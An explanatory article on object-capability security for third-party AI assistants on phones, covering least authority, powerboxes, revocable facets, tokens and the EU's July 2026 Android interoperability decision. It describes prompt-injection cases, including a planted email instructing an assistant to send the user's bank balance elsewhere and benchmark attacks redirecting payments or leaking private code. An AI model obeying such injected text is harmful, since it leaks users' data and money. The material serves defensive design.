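# Object-capability security for third-party AI assistants on personal devices, and its limits when the assistant is a learned model

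## The assistant on the device and the object-capability model

Object-capability security is a way of building software in which a program can affect the rest of a system only through the references it holds. A reference, or object capability, is an unforgeable handle that names a resource and gives the right to use it. The resource might be a file, an email thread or another program. A program without a reference to a file cannot open that file, no matter who started the program. The idea comes from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, each of which ran many people's programs at once. It matters for phones and laptops now because AI assistants need to read from many applications and act in them.

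An assistant here means a third-party AI service that works across a device's applications and comes separately from the operating system. ChatGPT on an Android phone fits this definition, but Google's Gemini does not, because Google also makes Android and can build its own assistant into it. An outside company's assistant has to work through an interface, and how much access that interface should give is the subject of a dispute in the European Union over opening Android and iOS to rival assistants.

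### What an assistant needs from the device

Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* gives the example of a typical request to book a table at a good tapas restaurant nearby and invite the whole book club. To do this, the assistant needs access to a messaging or email application, the calendar, the contacts and the phone's current location. An ordinary application needs one or two such things for a fixed purpose. Signal, a messaging application, reads the contact list to find out which contacts also have Signal, and a navigation application reads the location. An assistant has no fixed purpose and becomes more useful with every application and data store it can reach, so its supplier always has a reason to ask for more access.

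Third-party assistants are gaining wider access to personal devices and applications. Users can already make ChatGPT the default assistant on an Android phone, but in that role it only talks and answers questions. Mehta (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, reported signs that OpenAI is testing versions that place calls, send and receive text messages, control media playback and view the screen. Products with wide access are already on the mass market. OpenAI's Dots, proactive assistants that work across a user's applications, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Meta's rival Muse can send emails and make payments through other applications, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026).

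Much of an assistant usually runs off the phone. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the AI model, which often runs on a remote server, from the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, data and tools. The harness often runs on the user's own machine, with access to local files. Privacy International says assistants rely on the cloud because some tasks need more computing power than a phone has and because people want the same assistant on all their devices. Processing on the device is becoming more common, but Amazon, for example, withdrew the setting that let Echo owners keep their data from going to the company's servers, citing its new generative features. What an assistant reads on the phone may therefore leave the phone even when there is no fault or attack.

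### The model inside the assistant

Such an assistant is built around a language model, a program that continues text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large amount of writing. The model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and there is no complete specification to check that behaviour against.

The model's only input when it produces an output is its context, a single sequence of text that includes the supplier's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any email or web page the harness has fetched. Markers separate these parts, but how much weight the model gives each one depends on its training rather than on a hard rule.

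Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. An email or calendar invitation can carry such instructions, and Privacy International suggests that a cleverly named Spotify playlist might be enough.

An AI assistant acts through tools, which are operations such as "send this email". *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an AI agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. The model writes a request for an operation. The harness, which is ordinary code, carries out the request with whatever credentials it has and adds the result to the model's context. The choice of tool and the details of the request come from the learned model.

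### The trouble with the user's full powers

In *Robust Composition* (2006), Mark Miller, a computer scientist who became the main theorist of object capabilities, used Solitaire to illustrate the danger of giving a program more power than it needs. The game needs only some processor time and memory, a window to draw in, the user's clicks and keystrokes, and one file for the score. But on the widely deployed operating systems of the time, it ran with all its user's powers, so it could delete any file the user could delete, search the user's email for something to sell, or install a back door. Even if the game isn't malicious, an attacker who takes control of it through a bug gains the same powers.

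An assistant that runs with its user's full powers is in the same position as Solitaire, but is more exposed. Stanley and colleagues write that it can disclose private data even if its supplier means no harm, either because the model makes a mistake or because somebody manipulates it, for instance by prompt injection. To manipulate the model, an attacker may only need to send the user an email, without finding a flaw in the program's code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a trade-off in which a broad grant of authority helps the agent finish its task but also lets an injected instruction use authority that the task never needed.

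Miller's remedy is the principle of least authority, under which each program gets only the authority it needs to do its job. That authority must still be sufficient. A Solitaire program that runs in a sealed box is safe but cannot save a score. A fixed list of rights that the user approves at installation is better, but Miller objects that nobody knows in advance what a program will need, because its needs change as it runs. This problem is worse for an assistant, whose job changes with everything the user says. A list that covered every possible request would grant far more authority than any single request needs.

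### Access lists and ambient authority

Most computers control access with access control lists. Each resource has a list of the users or programs that may use it, and the system checks the list at every attempt. We can draw these permissions as a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource. An access control list is one column of this table. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program has its own list of the resources it can use. Since the table is the same either way, many computer scientists concluded that the two designs are equivalent.

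In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that access lists and capabilities are equivalent only while the table of rights stays fixed. Once the system runs and rights change, it matters whether rights are recorded with the resource or with the party that holds them. Access lists have to name the parties they admit, and because short-lived parties are hard to name, the lists in practice name something stable, such as a user account. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual running programs as separate parties, but every capability system they knew of did. The difference is large for an assistant, because an entry for "the assistant" in the email application's list covers everything the assistant will ever do there. A capability system can give one instance (one running copy of the assistant's model, with its own context and memory)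 access to a single email thread, and give another instance, working on something else, no access to email.

Access lists also tend to produce ambient authority, which is power a program has because of who runs it and can use without presenting any particular reference. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is allowed through. When a program on a Unix system tries to open a file, it supplies only the file's name, and the system allows or refuses the request based on whose program it is. Because the program never selects which of its powers it is using, it can become a confused deputy, a program that someone without its authority induces to use that authority on their behalf.

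Miller compares two Unix commands that copy one file into another. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs access to the user's whole file system. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell, which is the program that reads the user's commands, opens foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing, then passes the open files to the copying program. The copying program needs no other access. Unix runs both commands with all the user's authority, so the second is no safer on an ordinary machine, but only the second could work without that authority.

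### How a program comes to hold a reference

An object-capability system makes the second style the only style. Programs, and the parts of programs, are objects that interact solely by sending messages along references, and a message can carry further references. In Miller's account there are only four ways in which an object can come to hold a reference to another:

- Initial conditions: it already held the reference when the system started.
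- Creation: it made the other object, and at that moment nothing else refers to the new object.
- Endowment: its own creator already held the reference and built it in from the start.
- Introduction: a third object that holds references to both passes one of them along in a message.

A component cannot obtain a reference to a resource just by knowing its name or belonging to a particular user. If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, no sequence of messages can ever connect them, because no object can reach both groups to introduce them. An engineer can therefore draw the references as arrows and see which parts of a system a component might eventually reach, without knowing its code. Miller distinguishes permission, which is what a component may do directly, from authority, which is everything it can bring about through others. A chain of arrows shows where a component could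 gain either.

The argument holds only if objects have no other way to obtain references or communicate. In C++, a program can forge a reference by turning an arbitrary number into a memory address. Java and Smalltalk allow shared variables that any object can change, so objects can communicate without a reference between them. Applications on a phone could do the same if they could all read and write one clipboard.

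### From MIT to *Robust Composition*

The word "capability" in this sense goes back to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn at MIT. Their *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1965, published as a journal article in 1966) describes a supervisor for a machine that runs many people's programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such systems, every running computation has a list of capabilities, each of which points to an object and states the allowed actions, such as reading or writing. The program picks a capability by its position in the list. A computation can also start a subordinate one with an empty list and copy any of its own capabilities into that list. One purpose was to let a user debug an untested procedure without the risk that a mistake in it would destroy the user's other work. A phone owner trying out an assistant is in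 much the same situation.

MIT built the first working version on a PDP-1 minicomputer that served five typewriters, and students used it until the mid-1970s. A group at the University of Chicago began a machine in 1967 that kept capabilities in hardware registers separate from ordinary data, so that no user program could fabricate one. The group never finished it, but later designers adopted its method of protecting memory. Miller and colleagues count CAP, Hydra, KeyKOS and EROS among the operating systems that followed.

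Miller's 2006 dissertation connected this work to object-oriented programming, where programmers already passed references between objects. Miller argued that if a language closes the loopholes, those references are capabilities, and the ordinary work of deciding which object needs to know about which other object also limits damage. Miller presented the programming language E and CapDesk, a desktop built in it, as working examples. Writers on AI agents have since adopted the idea. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) borrows Miller's rule that the holder of a capability can derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that agents should carry "task-scoped capabilities rather than ambient credentials".

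### Mail, Calendar and Bank

Suppose a phone has three applications, Mail, Calendar and Bank, and an assistant from an outside company. The user says, "Answer Dana's email with a time I am free on Thursday." To do this, the assistant needs to read one email thread, read Thursday's free and busy slots, and reply to that thread. A typical broad grant gives it much more access, because the user connects it to Mail and Calendar and lets it see and operate the screen.

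| Application | What the request needs | What a broad grant gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read Dana's thread and reply to it | Read, search and delete all messages; write to any address |
| Calendar | Read Thursday's free and busy slots | Read and change every event, with its title, guests and notes |
| Bank | Nothing | Read balances whenever Bank is on the screen; perhaps make payments |

Suppose a stranger's message in the same inbox contains hidden instructions to look up the user's balance and send it to some address. Under the broad grant, the assistant may read this message while looking for Dana's, and if the model follows the instructions, the phone allows every step. Under the narrow grant, the stranger's message never enters the model's context, and the assistant has no reference that leads to Bank.

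The narrow grant protects less if the hidden text is in Dana's own email, perhaps because somebody has taken over Dana's account. The assistant can still reply, so it can offer a false time, insult Dana, or repeat the whole thread to anyone who has since joined it. The damage is far smaller than before, but references alone do not prevent all of it.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), which builds on Dennis and Van Horn, writes such a grant as a capability c = (t, params, scope, ttl, σ): a tool, the parameters the agent may give it, the type of operation (read, write or execute), a time limit, and a cryptographic signature that ties the grant to its issuer. For the reply, t would be Mail's reply function, params would fix Dana's thread, scope would be "write", and ttl might be ten minutes. Before each use, a checker confirms that the agent holds a valid capability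 for the tool, the arguments fall within params, the operation is within scope, and the time has not run out, but these checks cannot establish that the reply is true.

A signed token is also not quite an object capability. Miller and colleagues class signed certificates with physical keys because the holder can give a copy to anyone, whereas an object reference can be passed only along existing references. This difference matters in practice when the holder is a language model, because a token in the model's context is text that the model can write into an email.

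"Dana's email" in the user's request is a name, just as "foo.txt" is, so something must find the thread it refers to. If the assistant does this itself, it must search the mailbox, so it needs access to every thread. If Mail or the operating system finds the thread and hands it over, as the shell does with open files, the assistant needs access only to that thread, provided it is the right one.

Can references limit an assistant to those three things in each application on a real phone? And what changes because the assistant is a learned model, so that a sentence in Dana's email can affect how it uses those references?

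## How a device can hand an assistant narrow references

To handle the Dana request, a device built on object capabilities can give the assistant references to three small objects: one for reading the thread, one for replying and one for Thursday's free times. Each is a facet, an object that exposes only part of what a larger object can do. Mail's mailbox object can search, delete and send, but the facet for reading Dana's thread can only return that thread. Programmers call this attenuation, because it makes a weaker reference from a stronger one.

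### Choosing the thread

Something other than the assistant has to establish which thread the user means before trusted code can make the facets. Object-capability systems use a powerbox for this, a trusted dialogue in which choosing an item also grants access to it. A file picker works this way if the application using it has no other access to the disk.

Sandstorm, a platform that runs web applications in isolated copies called grains, has a working powerbox. In its documentation's example, a grain needs to add events to the user's calendar. The grain has no information about which calendar application the user has or how many calendars there are, so it sends a description of the kind of object it needs, with a short label for the user to read later. Sandstorm lists everything that fits the description, and the user picks one. The grain gets back a claim token, which works only in the user's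 current session, and exchanges it for a lasting reference to the chosen calendar.

Sandstorm never asks whether an application may access the calendar, because the user grants access by choosing a calendar. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) explains that yes-or-no questions protect people poorly because they seem pointless when people do want to grant access, so people learn to ignore them.

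For the Dana request, the assistant would ask the powerbox for an email thread to read and answer, and for one day's free and busy times, with "Dana" and "Thursday" as search hints. Mail's own picker would open inside the powerbox window, which Sandstorm supports, with Dana's latest thread at the top. The user would tap the thread and confirm the day. At this point, the assistant would still have seen no email or search results.

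The user has to trust the powerbox, Mail's picker, and the path between them and the screen. A malicious application might cover a button with a false label, or slide the button under the user's finger at the last moment. Roesner and colleagues designed permission buttons that resist both tricks. An application can place such a button in its window but can't draw on it, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, activates the button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. The kernel also checks that the tap comes from a physical device such as the touchscreen. An assistant that can operate the screen could get around this by tapping the thread on the user's behalf, so the device has to prevent the assistant from operating the powerbox.

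### The three facets

The code below is a JavaScript-style sketch. Mail would run `makeThreadReader` and `makeReplier` after the user chooses, and Calendar would run `makeFreeBusy`.

```
function makeThreadReader(thread) {
  return harden({
    read() { return plainTextCopy(thread.messages); }
  });
}

function makeReplier(thread, recipients) {
  const to = [...recipients];      // fixed when the user confirms
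  let sent = false;
  return harden({
    send(text) {
      if (sent) throw Error("already replied");
      sent = true;
      mail.send({ to, inReplyTo: thread.id, body: String(text) });
    }
  });
}

function makeFreeBusy(calendar, day) {
  return harden({
    busy() {
      return calendar.eventsOn(day)
        .map(event => ({ start: event.start, end: event.end }));
    }
  });
}
```

The `harden` function freezes an object and everything it exposes, so the assistant can't replace a facet's operations with its own. The reader returns a copy of the messages so that the assistant can't change the stored list. Van Cutsem's *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* illustrates this risk with a shared log whose read operation returns its internal list. A module that is supposed only to read the log can erase it by setting the list's length to zero.

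The reply facet fixes the recipients when the user confirms the thread. Someone who joins the thread later won't receive the reply, and the model can't supply another address. The free/busy facet returns only start and end times, so the titles, guests and notes stay in Calendar.

Fixing the recipient matters a good deal in practice. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested grants that limited which functions an agent could call but not the arguments it could pass. The agent ran on seL4, a small kernel built on capabilities, and faced 249 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent's tools return. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent had a capability for every function, and 7% of the time when it had capabilities only for the functions each task needed. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used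 `send_money`, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. A payment facet with a fixed payee would refuse such a transfer, as long as the payee doesn't come from text the attacker can write.

The 7% is a best case, because Alhindi took the list of needed functions from the benchmark's own solutions. A phone would have to infer that list from the user's request. The narrow grants may also have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, it finished 58% of tasks instead of 68%, though with only 37 tasks the difference could be chance.

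### Taking the references back

In Miller's account, an object capability gives its holder full and perpetual access to an object, so revoking that access requires another object between the holder and the original. The usual design is the caretaker, which David Redell described in 1974. It takes the object to protect and returns a forwarder that passes requests to it and a gate that switches the forwarder off.

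```
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  const forwarder = harden({
    call(operation, ...args) {
      if (!enabled) throw Error("revoked");
      return target[operation](...args);
    }
  });
  const gate = harden({ disable() { enabled = false; } });
  return [forwarder, gate];
}

// The powerbox has received three facets from Mail and Calendar.
const [reader, readerGate]   = makeCaretaker(threadFacet);
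const [replier, replierGate] = makeCaretaker(replyFacet);
const [times, timesGate]     = makeCaretaker(timesFacet);
assistant.start({ reader, replier, times });

// After the reply, or after ten minutes:
for (const gate of [readerGate, replierGate, timesGate]) gate.disable();
```

The assistant receives only the three forwarders. Its harness calls `reader.call("read")` and adds the thread to the model's context, then calls `times.call("busy")`. The model picks a free hour and writes a reply, which the harness passes to `replier.call("send", text)`. The powerbox then disables the gates, which makes any later call fail but does not erase what the model has already read.

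Some researchers argued that capability systems can't revoke access. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces this claim to an analysis that looked only at permissions. The assistant never had permission to use Mail's facet directly, and after revocation it can still call the forwarder. It loses authority because the forwarder no longer passes anything on. Because the assistant's access is indirect, an audit that listed everything with a direct reference to Dana's thread would miss it, so the powerbox has to keep its own record of grants. Sandstorm keeps such a record using labels that applications supply, and the user can look through them and revoke a connection.

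Someone also has to revoke each permission when it is no longer needed. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes a system called PORTICO that addresses "lingering authority", a permission that stays valid after its subtask has ended. PORTICO withdraws each token as soon as its subtask finishes. For the Dana request, the end of the subtask is easy to identify because the reply facet works only once.

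### Membranes

A caretaker protects the thread only if the object behind the caretaker never returns a direct reference. Suppose Mail's reader returned live message objects instead of text, and each message linked back to its mailbox. The assistant could follow that link and keep a reference to the mailbox even after the powerbox had disabled the gate.

A membrane wraps an object behind a gate, as a caretaker does, but also wraps every other object that passes through it, including those returned by calls. One gate disables all the wrappers together, so the assistant can't keep using objects it obtained through the membrane after access is revoked. Plain data such as text and numbers passes unwrapped, because revocation can't remove what the assistant has already learned.

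Wrapping works in both directions. If the user wants to know when Dana answers, the assistant can give Mail a function to call when a new message arrives. The membrane wraps this function as it enters Mail, so when Mail calls it with a live message object, the assistant receives a wrapped message. According to Miller, this keeps the two sides apart even if both try to stay connected, whereas a caretaker relies on Mail to behave well.

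Security therefore depends on the membrane's code, which Van Cutsem warns is hard to write correctly. The membrane has to intercept all the many ways JavaScript objects can interact. It also has to return the same wrapper each time the same object passes through, or ordinary code breaks. Firefox has used membranes widely to separate websites from each other and from the browser's privileged code. Membranes don't protect against a component that crashes or uses up the machine's resources. Facets that return only plain data, like the three above, don't need a membrane, which is a good reason to design them that way.

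### What makes a reference unforgeable

Narrow references don't help if the assistant can make up a reference to the mailbox. Systems prevent that at several levels, from the processor up to the programming language.

seL4 keeps capabilities in tables in kernel memory that no program can access directly. A program selects a capability by its position in the program's own table, much as in Dennis and Van Horn's design, and a made-up position leads to an empty slot. In Alhindi's tests, models that followed injected instructions made 2,095 calls to functions for which the agent had no capability, and the kernel refused every one. A capability can also carry a badge, a number that the kernel delivers with each call and the caller can't change. Mail could use badges to tell which instance of an assistant is calling without relying on the instance to identify itself.

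seL4's developers have machine-checked proofs that its code follows its specification and that a component can change or read only what its capabilities allow. The proofs cover particular configurations, assume correct hardware, and leave out timing channels, through which a program leaks information by how long it takes to do something. Alhindi's prototype ran in an emulator in a configuration the proofs don't cover.

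Capsicum brings part of this design to FreeBSD, a Unix system. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file in a table the kernel keeps for that program. Capsicum adds a mode in which a program can't open anything by a global name and must work with the descriptors it has or receives. Capsicum also lets a program remove rights from a descriptor, such as the right to write.

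Descriptors help when the program's instructions come from a language model. *String processing errors* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, considers a model that may read the folder `/data` and supplies the path `/data/../etc/passwd`. This path starts in the permitted folder but leads to the system's list of user accounts, and a check of the path's text may miss this. On FreeBSD and Linux, trusted code can open `/data` and have the kernel resolve the rest of the path only beneath that descriptor.

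CHERI, an extension to processor designs, does the same job in hardware. An ordinary pointer is just a memory address, so C++ programs can forge one. A CHERI pointer also carries the bounds of the memory it covers, a set of permissions, and a validity tag that ordinary instructions can't set. A program can narrow the bounds but not widen them, and if it overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag. CHERI can therefore separate components that share one program's memory, which a conventional kernel doesn't do.

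A programming language can give the same guarantee in software. JavaScript programs can't forge references, but modules in one application share built-in objects. In an example from Van Cutsem's lecture, a hostile module replaces the built-in operation that adds an item to a list, and the shared log silently stops recording. Hardened JavaScript freezes these objects and runs each module in a compartment with no access to files or the network unless the application grants it. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to isolate plugins. The guarantee depends on the JavaScript engine and everything underneath it, so it would not cover an assistant that also runs ordinary machine code. On a phone, an outside company's assistant would run as a separate process, so its references to Mail would have to go through the kernel. Hardened JavaScript would be more useful inside Mail, for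 isolating a facet's code from the rest of the application.

### When the model runs in the cloud

The kernel, the processor and the language can protect references only on their own machine. If only the model runs on the supplier's server, the references can stay on the phone with the harness, which is the only part that uses them. If the harness also runs on the server, the phone has to send the server something to present later, usually a string of data called a token.

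Miller and Shapiro distinguish objects from data. Using an object requires permission, but anyone who learns a piece of data has it, even if it is somebody's private key. Cryptography can make a token very hard to guess or alter, but the token is still data, so anyone who learns it has it.

Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed for cloud services, show how far a string can imitate a reference. A macaroon contains an identifier and a list of caveats, which are conditions on its use. It also contains a signature made with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Someone who sees the code can't work out the key. For Dana's thread, Mail's server would start from a secret key K and a random identifier, and each caveat would add a link:

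- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "thread = Dana's")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time ≤ 15:10")

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier codes. Anyone who has it can add another caveat by computing HMAC(s₃, new caveat) and pass on the narrower version with the new code in place of s₃. They would need s₂ to remove the time limit, and they can't work that out from s₃. When the token comes back with a request, Mail's server recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the token's final code, and checks each caveat.

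The phone can therefore narrow a macaroon itself without contacting Mail's server. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, points out that only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope in OAuth, the most widely deployed system for granting online access. It also argues that macaroon caveats are too simple to express time limits or restrictions on a tool's parameters. That seems too strong, since Birgisson and colleagues give examples of time limits and describe caveats on a request's arguments.

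One disadvantage of macaroons is that only the service that issued one can check it, because nobody else has K. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuits, a newer kind of token that uses public-key signatures so that other services can check it without the secret. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests building tokens for AI agents on macaroons or Biscuits, so that each agent can add restrictions before passing work to the next.

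Copying remains the main weakness, because whoever presents a macaroon gets the access. Birgisson and colleagues reduce the risk with caveats about context. A token might work only from one network address, or only with fresh proof from another service that the user is still logged in. Macaroons also take so little computation to create that they can expire within seconds, which limits what a thief can do and reduces the need for separate revocation. *AGENTCAP* (2026) binds each token to one agent and one session, and a separate gateway verifies it before forwarding a call. A copied token should be useless to anyone else, but this doesn't stop an attacker who manipulates the agent it is bound to. *AGENTCAP* notes that narrow scope is insufficient when an attacker controls the arguments of a legitimate operation.

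With tokens, an engineer can no longer follow references to work out what a component might reach, because two parties can share a token with no reference between them, for instance through a log file. The supplier's server is also what Miller and Shapiro call an uncontrolled subject, because the user can't tell what connections it had before the phone contacted it. Mail can limit which requests it accepts from the server, but has no control over where the server sends information about the thread.

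### Endo Familiar

The copying problem becomes much smaller if the model handles only names that mean nothing elsewhere. Endo, a project that grew out of hardened JavaScript, takes this approach, and its Endo Familiar prototype gives an AI agent references by name. kriskowal's *Create Endo AI Agent Capp* describes a design for such an agent. The agent can store references under "pet names", labels private to their holder. It can also exchange messages with the user, request and save capabilities, and run code in one isolated worker. It must request even the network endpoint and credential it needs to reach its language model.

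In this arrangement, the user might give the agent the three facets under the names `dana-thread`, `dana-reply` and `thursday`. The model writes a few lines of code using those names, and the agent submits the code as a request for evaluation, which the user sees. Endo looks up each name in the agent's own table. If an injected instruction makes the model write `bank`, Endo finds no entry for it. If the model copies `dana-thread` into an email, the recipient gains no access.

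Many users can't judge code, so showing it to them, as this design does, may add little protection. kriskowal's issue is a plan for building the agent and includes no attack tests, so it can't be compared with Alhindi's measurements.

### What applications must provide

Somebody has to write the three facets. In Sandstorm, an application appears in the powerbox only after its developer has declared which interfaces it offers. The sample calendar in the documentation offers read-only access and full access separately. Neither is narrow enough for the Dana request, which needs one day's free and busy times without the titles, so the developer would have to write a third interface.

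If Mail offers only the entire mailbox, the powerbox can hand over all of it or nothing. Someone could write an adapter that holds the broad access and offers narrow facets to the assistant. Alhindi suggests this for GitHub, where an injected instruction led an agent to copy private code into a public place, because the agent's token reached every repository. A separate tool could hold the token and let the agent reach only the repository it needs. The user must then trust the adapter with all of that access, and the adapter can narrow only what the underlying interface distinguishes. If an assistant works through the screen, an adapter can narrow very little, because a screenshot of an inbox has no operation for returning only Dana's thread.

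A provider can also add narrow access to an existing broad interface. capOS's *Standard App Capabilities (AppData, Powerbox, Attenuated Sharing)*, a design note for an operating system, gives Google Drive as an example. With the `drive.file` permission and Google's Picker, an application can access only the files the user selects for it. But an application that needs one paragraph still gets the whole document.

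Developers also have to learn an unfamiliar way of working. Alhindi couldn't run standard agent frameworks directly on seL4, so the prototype uses a reduced version of Python for the agents and small C programs for the tools. Studies of CHERI that Alhindi cites found that developers understood capabilities in principle but had trouble writing working code with them. Alhindi's system also fixes every capability before the machine starts. That suits an accounts office whose tasks are known in advance, but the facets for Dana's thread can't exist until the user asks for them. seL4 can create and revoke capabilities while it runs, but then nobody can read the complete list of grants before the system starts.

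## What Android and iOS expose, and what EU law requires

Neither Android nor iOS can give a third-party assistant the three facets for the Dana request. Both systems run each application in a sandbox, which prevents it from seeing or controlling other applications. An assistant has to work outside its own sandbox, so its powers depend on the interfaces that Google and Apple provide for this. Most of these interfaces are older than AI assistants, and they vary widely in how much access they give.

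### How an assistant gets out of its sandbox

The most familiar way for an application to get access to a user's data is the permission prompt. If an application requests calendar access and the user agrees, it can read every event in the phone's shared calendar until the user withdraws the permission. Contacts, location and the microphone work in much the same way. This is ambient authority over a class of resources, because the system checks only which application is making the request. An assistant that only needs to find a free hour on Thursday can therefore also read the notes on a medical appointment in March.

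Both systems also have narrower grants, as precise as a reference to one object. When a user chooses a photo in the system's photo picker, which is a powerbox, the application gets only that photo. On Android, a mail application can open an attachment in another company's PDF viewer by sending the viewer an address for that file, with temporary permission to read it. But Android records this permission against the receiving application, so two instances of an assistant inside one application would share it.

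Neither Android nor iOS has a permission that lets an app read the messages in another company's email app. Assistants usually connect to the email provider's server with a token instead, and Gmail's read-only token gives access to the whole mailbox. The phone isn't involved in this exchange, so it can't limit which messages the assistant can read.

On Android, the default assistant can also get the text on the screen and a screenshot when the user summons it. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) explains that Google also ties the default assistant role to AppSearch, a central store on the phone where applications put data to make it searchable. Only one application can hold the role at a time, so no rival can use AppSearch alongside Gemini. This is a very pure case of ambient authority, since the assistant gets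 access to the store by holding the role and doesn't have to identify what it needs.

AppFunctions come closer to object capabilities. An Android developer marks an operation, such as sending a message, and describes its parameters so that an assistant can call it without using the screen. However, if Mail's reply function takes the thread as a parameter that the assistant fills in, the assistant can reply to any thread. Alhindi found the same weakness in `send_money`. Google currently reserves AppFunctions for Gemini, according to Scott Morton.

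Apple's counterpart is App Intents. A developer declares actions and the objects they act on, such as a note or message thread, each object with its own identifier. Siri can then find a thread through the application's search and pass it to the action. Because the system looks up the object, this design could deliver a reference to that object alone. Apple's own software invokes the actions, though, so an outside assistant can offer its actions to Siri but can't use App Intents to operate Mail.

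Android's accessibility services are for people who can't use a screen in the usual way. Such a service can read what other applications display and press their buttons. Once the user switches it on, it works in Bank as well as in Mail. Apple (2026) cites SharkBot, a banking trojan that used this interface to read other applications, intercept login codes and fill in transfer forms. An assistant that uses the interface can do nearly everything the user can do on the phone. Google has been restricting the interface, and iOS has no equivalent for third-party applications.

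Google has built a more orderly version for Gemini, called Computer Control, in which the assistant operates an application in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. The system could limit the window to one application, but the assistant can do anything there that the user could, so a reference to Mail's window is in effect a reference to all of Mail.

### The decision of 16 July 2026

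Gemini can therefore read and do things on an Android phone that its rivals can't. The European Commission is trying to end this difference under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that places special obligations on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach users. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other providers, free of charge, effective interoperability with the same operating-system features that its own services use. The article requires equal access but doesn't set how much access any assistant should have.

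The European Commission opened case DMA.100220 on 27 January 2026 to specify what Article 6(7) requires for AI services on Android. Its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* presented draft measures on 27 April that would have given all applications equal access to the features. The final decision of 16 July binds Google but doesn't apply to iOS. Proceedings of this kind can't themselves end in a fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

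The decision covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's official explanation, *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Other counts differ because the Commission rearranged its list. The International Center for Law & Economics counted 13 features in the draft, and Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (2026) says 12 of those remained in the final decision. The commentary's twelfth feature is access to Google's own applications, such as Gmail and Calendar, which the Commission now includes under structured on-device integration. Proactive suggestions, a separate item in the draft, now appear under context-aware intelligence.

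Google must implement the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, except for letting several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. That feature is due in Android 19, by 1 August 2028 at the latest. The January 2027 deadlines in Scott Morton's paper come from the April draft.

The features must work on Android devices from all manufacturers, and Google can't make access depend on holding the default assistant role. When Google adds something to one of these features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time. The table groups the features as the Commission does. The last column is an assessment of how far an object-capability system could narrow each one.

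| Group | Feature | Can Google require certification? | Could a narrow reference express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No | Largely: the current screen, when the user asks |
| Invocation | Always-on wake-word detection | No | Partly: the audio after the wake word, if the system does the listening |
| Context | Central access to applications' stored data | Yes | Poorly |
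| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Yes | Poorly |
| Context | Ambient data from microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No | Only by sensor and length of time |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Yes | Yes, if the application fixes the object |
| Actions | Screen automation | Yes | Only down to a whole application |
| Actions | System integration, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes | Yes, one setting at a time |
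| Resources | Models already on the device | No | Yes, as a reference to one service |
| Resources | The assistant's own on-device models | No | Yes, as a fixed share of memory and processor time |
| Resources | Background execution | No | Yes, as a time limit |

### Which features can be narrowed

Structured actions fit object capabilities best. Mail could offer something like the reply facet for Dana's thread. System settings are easier still, since a reference for screen brightness need not allow anything else. The decision seems to allow such references, because the Commission says the decision doesn't specify the exact technical implementation. Wolters Kluwer observes that the final text dropped several of the draft's requirements for particular programming interfaces and instead set results that Google must achieve.

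The resource features mainly control how much memory, power and processor time an assistant may use. Capability systems can allocate these in fixed amounts. Models shared by several applications need more care because they may keep information between uses.

Access to the central data store is much harder to narrow. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that shows the user a flight number from an email when the user's partner asks about the flight in a message. A powerbox can't grant access to that email alone, because the user hasn't asked for anything and so hasn't chosen an email. The assistant has to search the stored data to find the relevant one. The phone could restrict the search to certain applications, or run the search itself and return only the matching line, but then the phone's software has to work out what is relevant.

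Context-aware intelligence has the same difficulty, because it is meant to act without a request, based on what is happening. The assistant may use the screen's contents and signals such as location to make suggestions.

With ambient data, the phone can limit which sensor an assistant uses and for how long, but it can't determine in advance which part of a conversation or screen will be relevant. If the user opens Bank during a screen-sharing session, the stream will include the balance unless Bank or the system blocks it.

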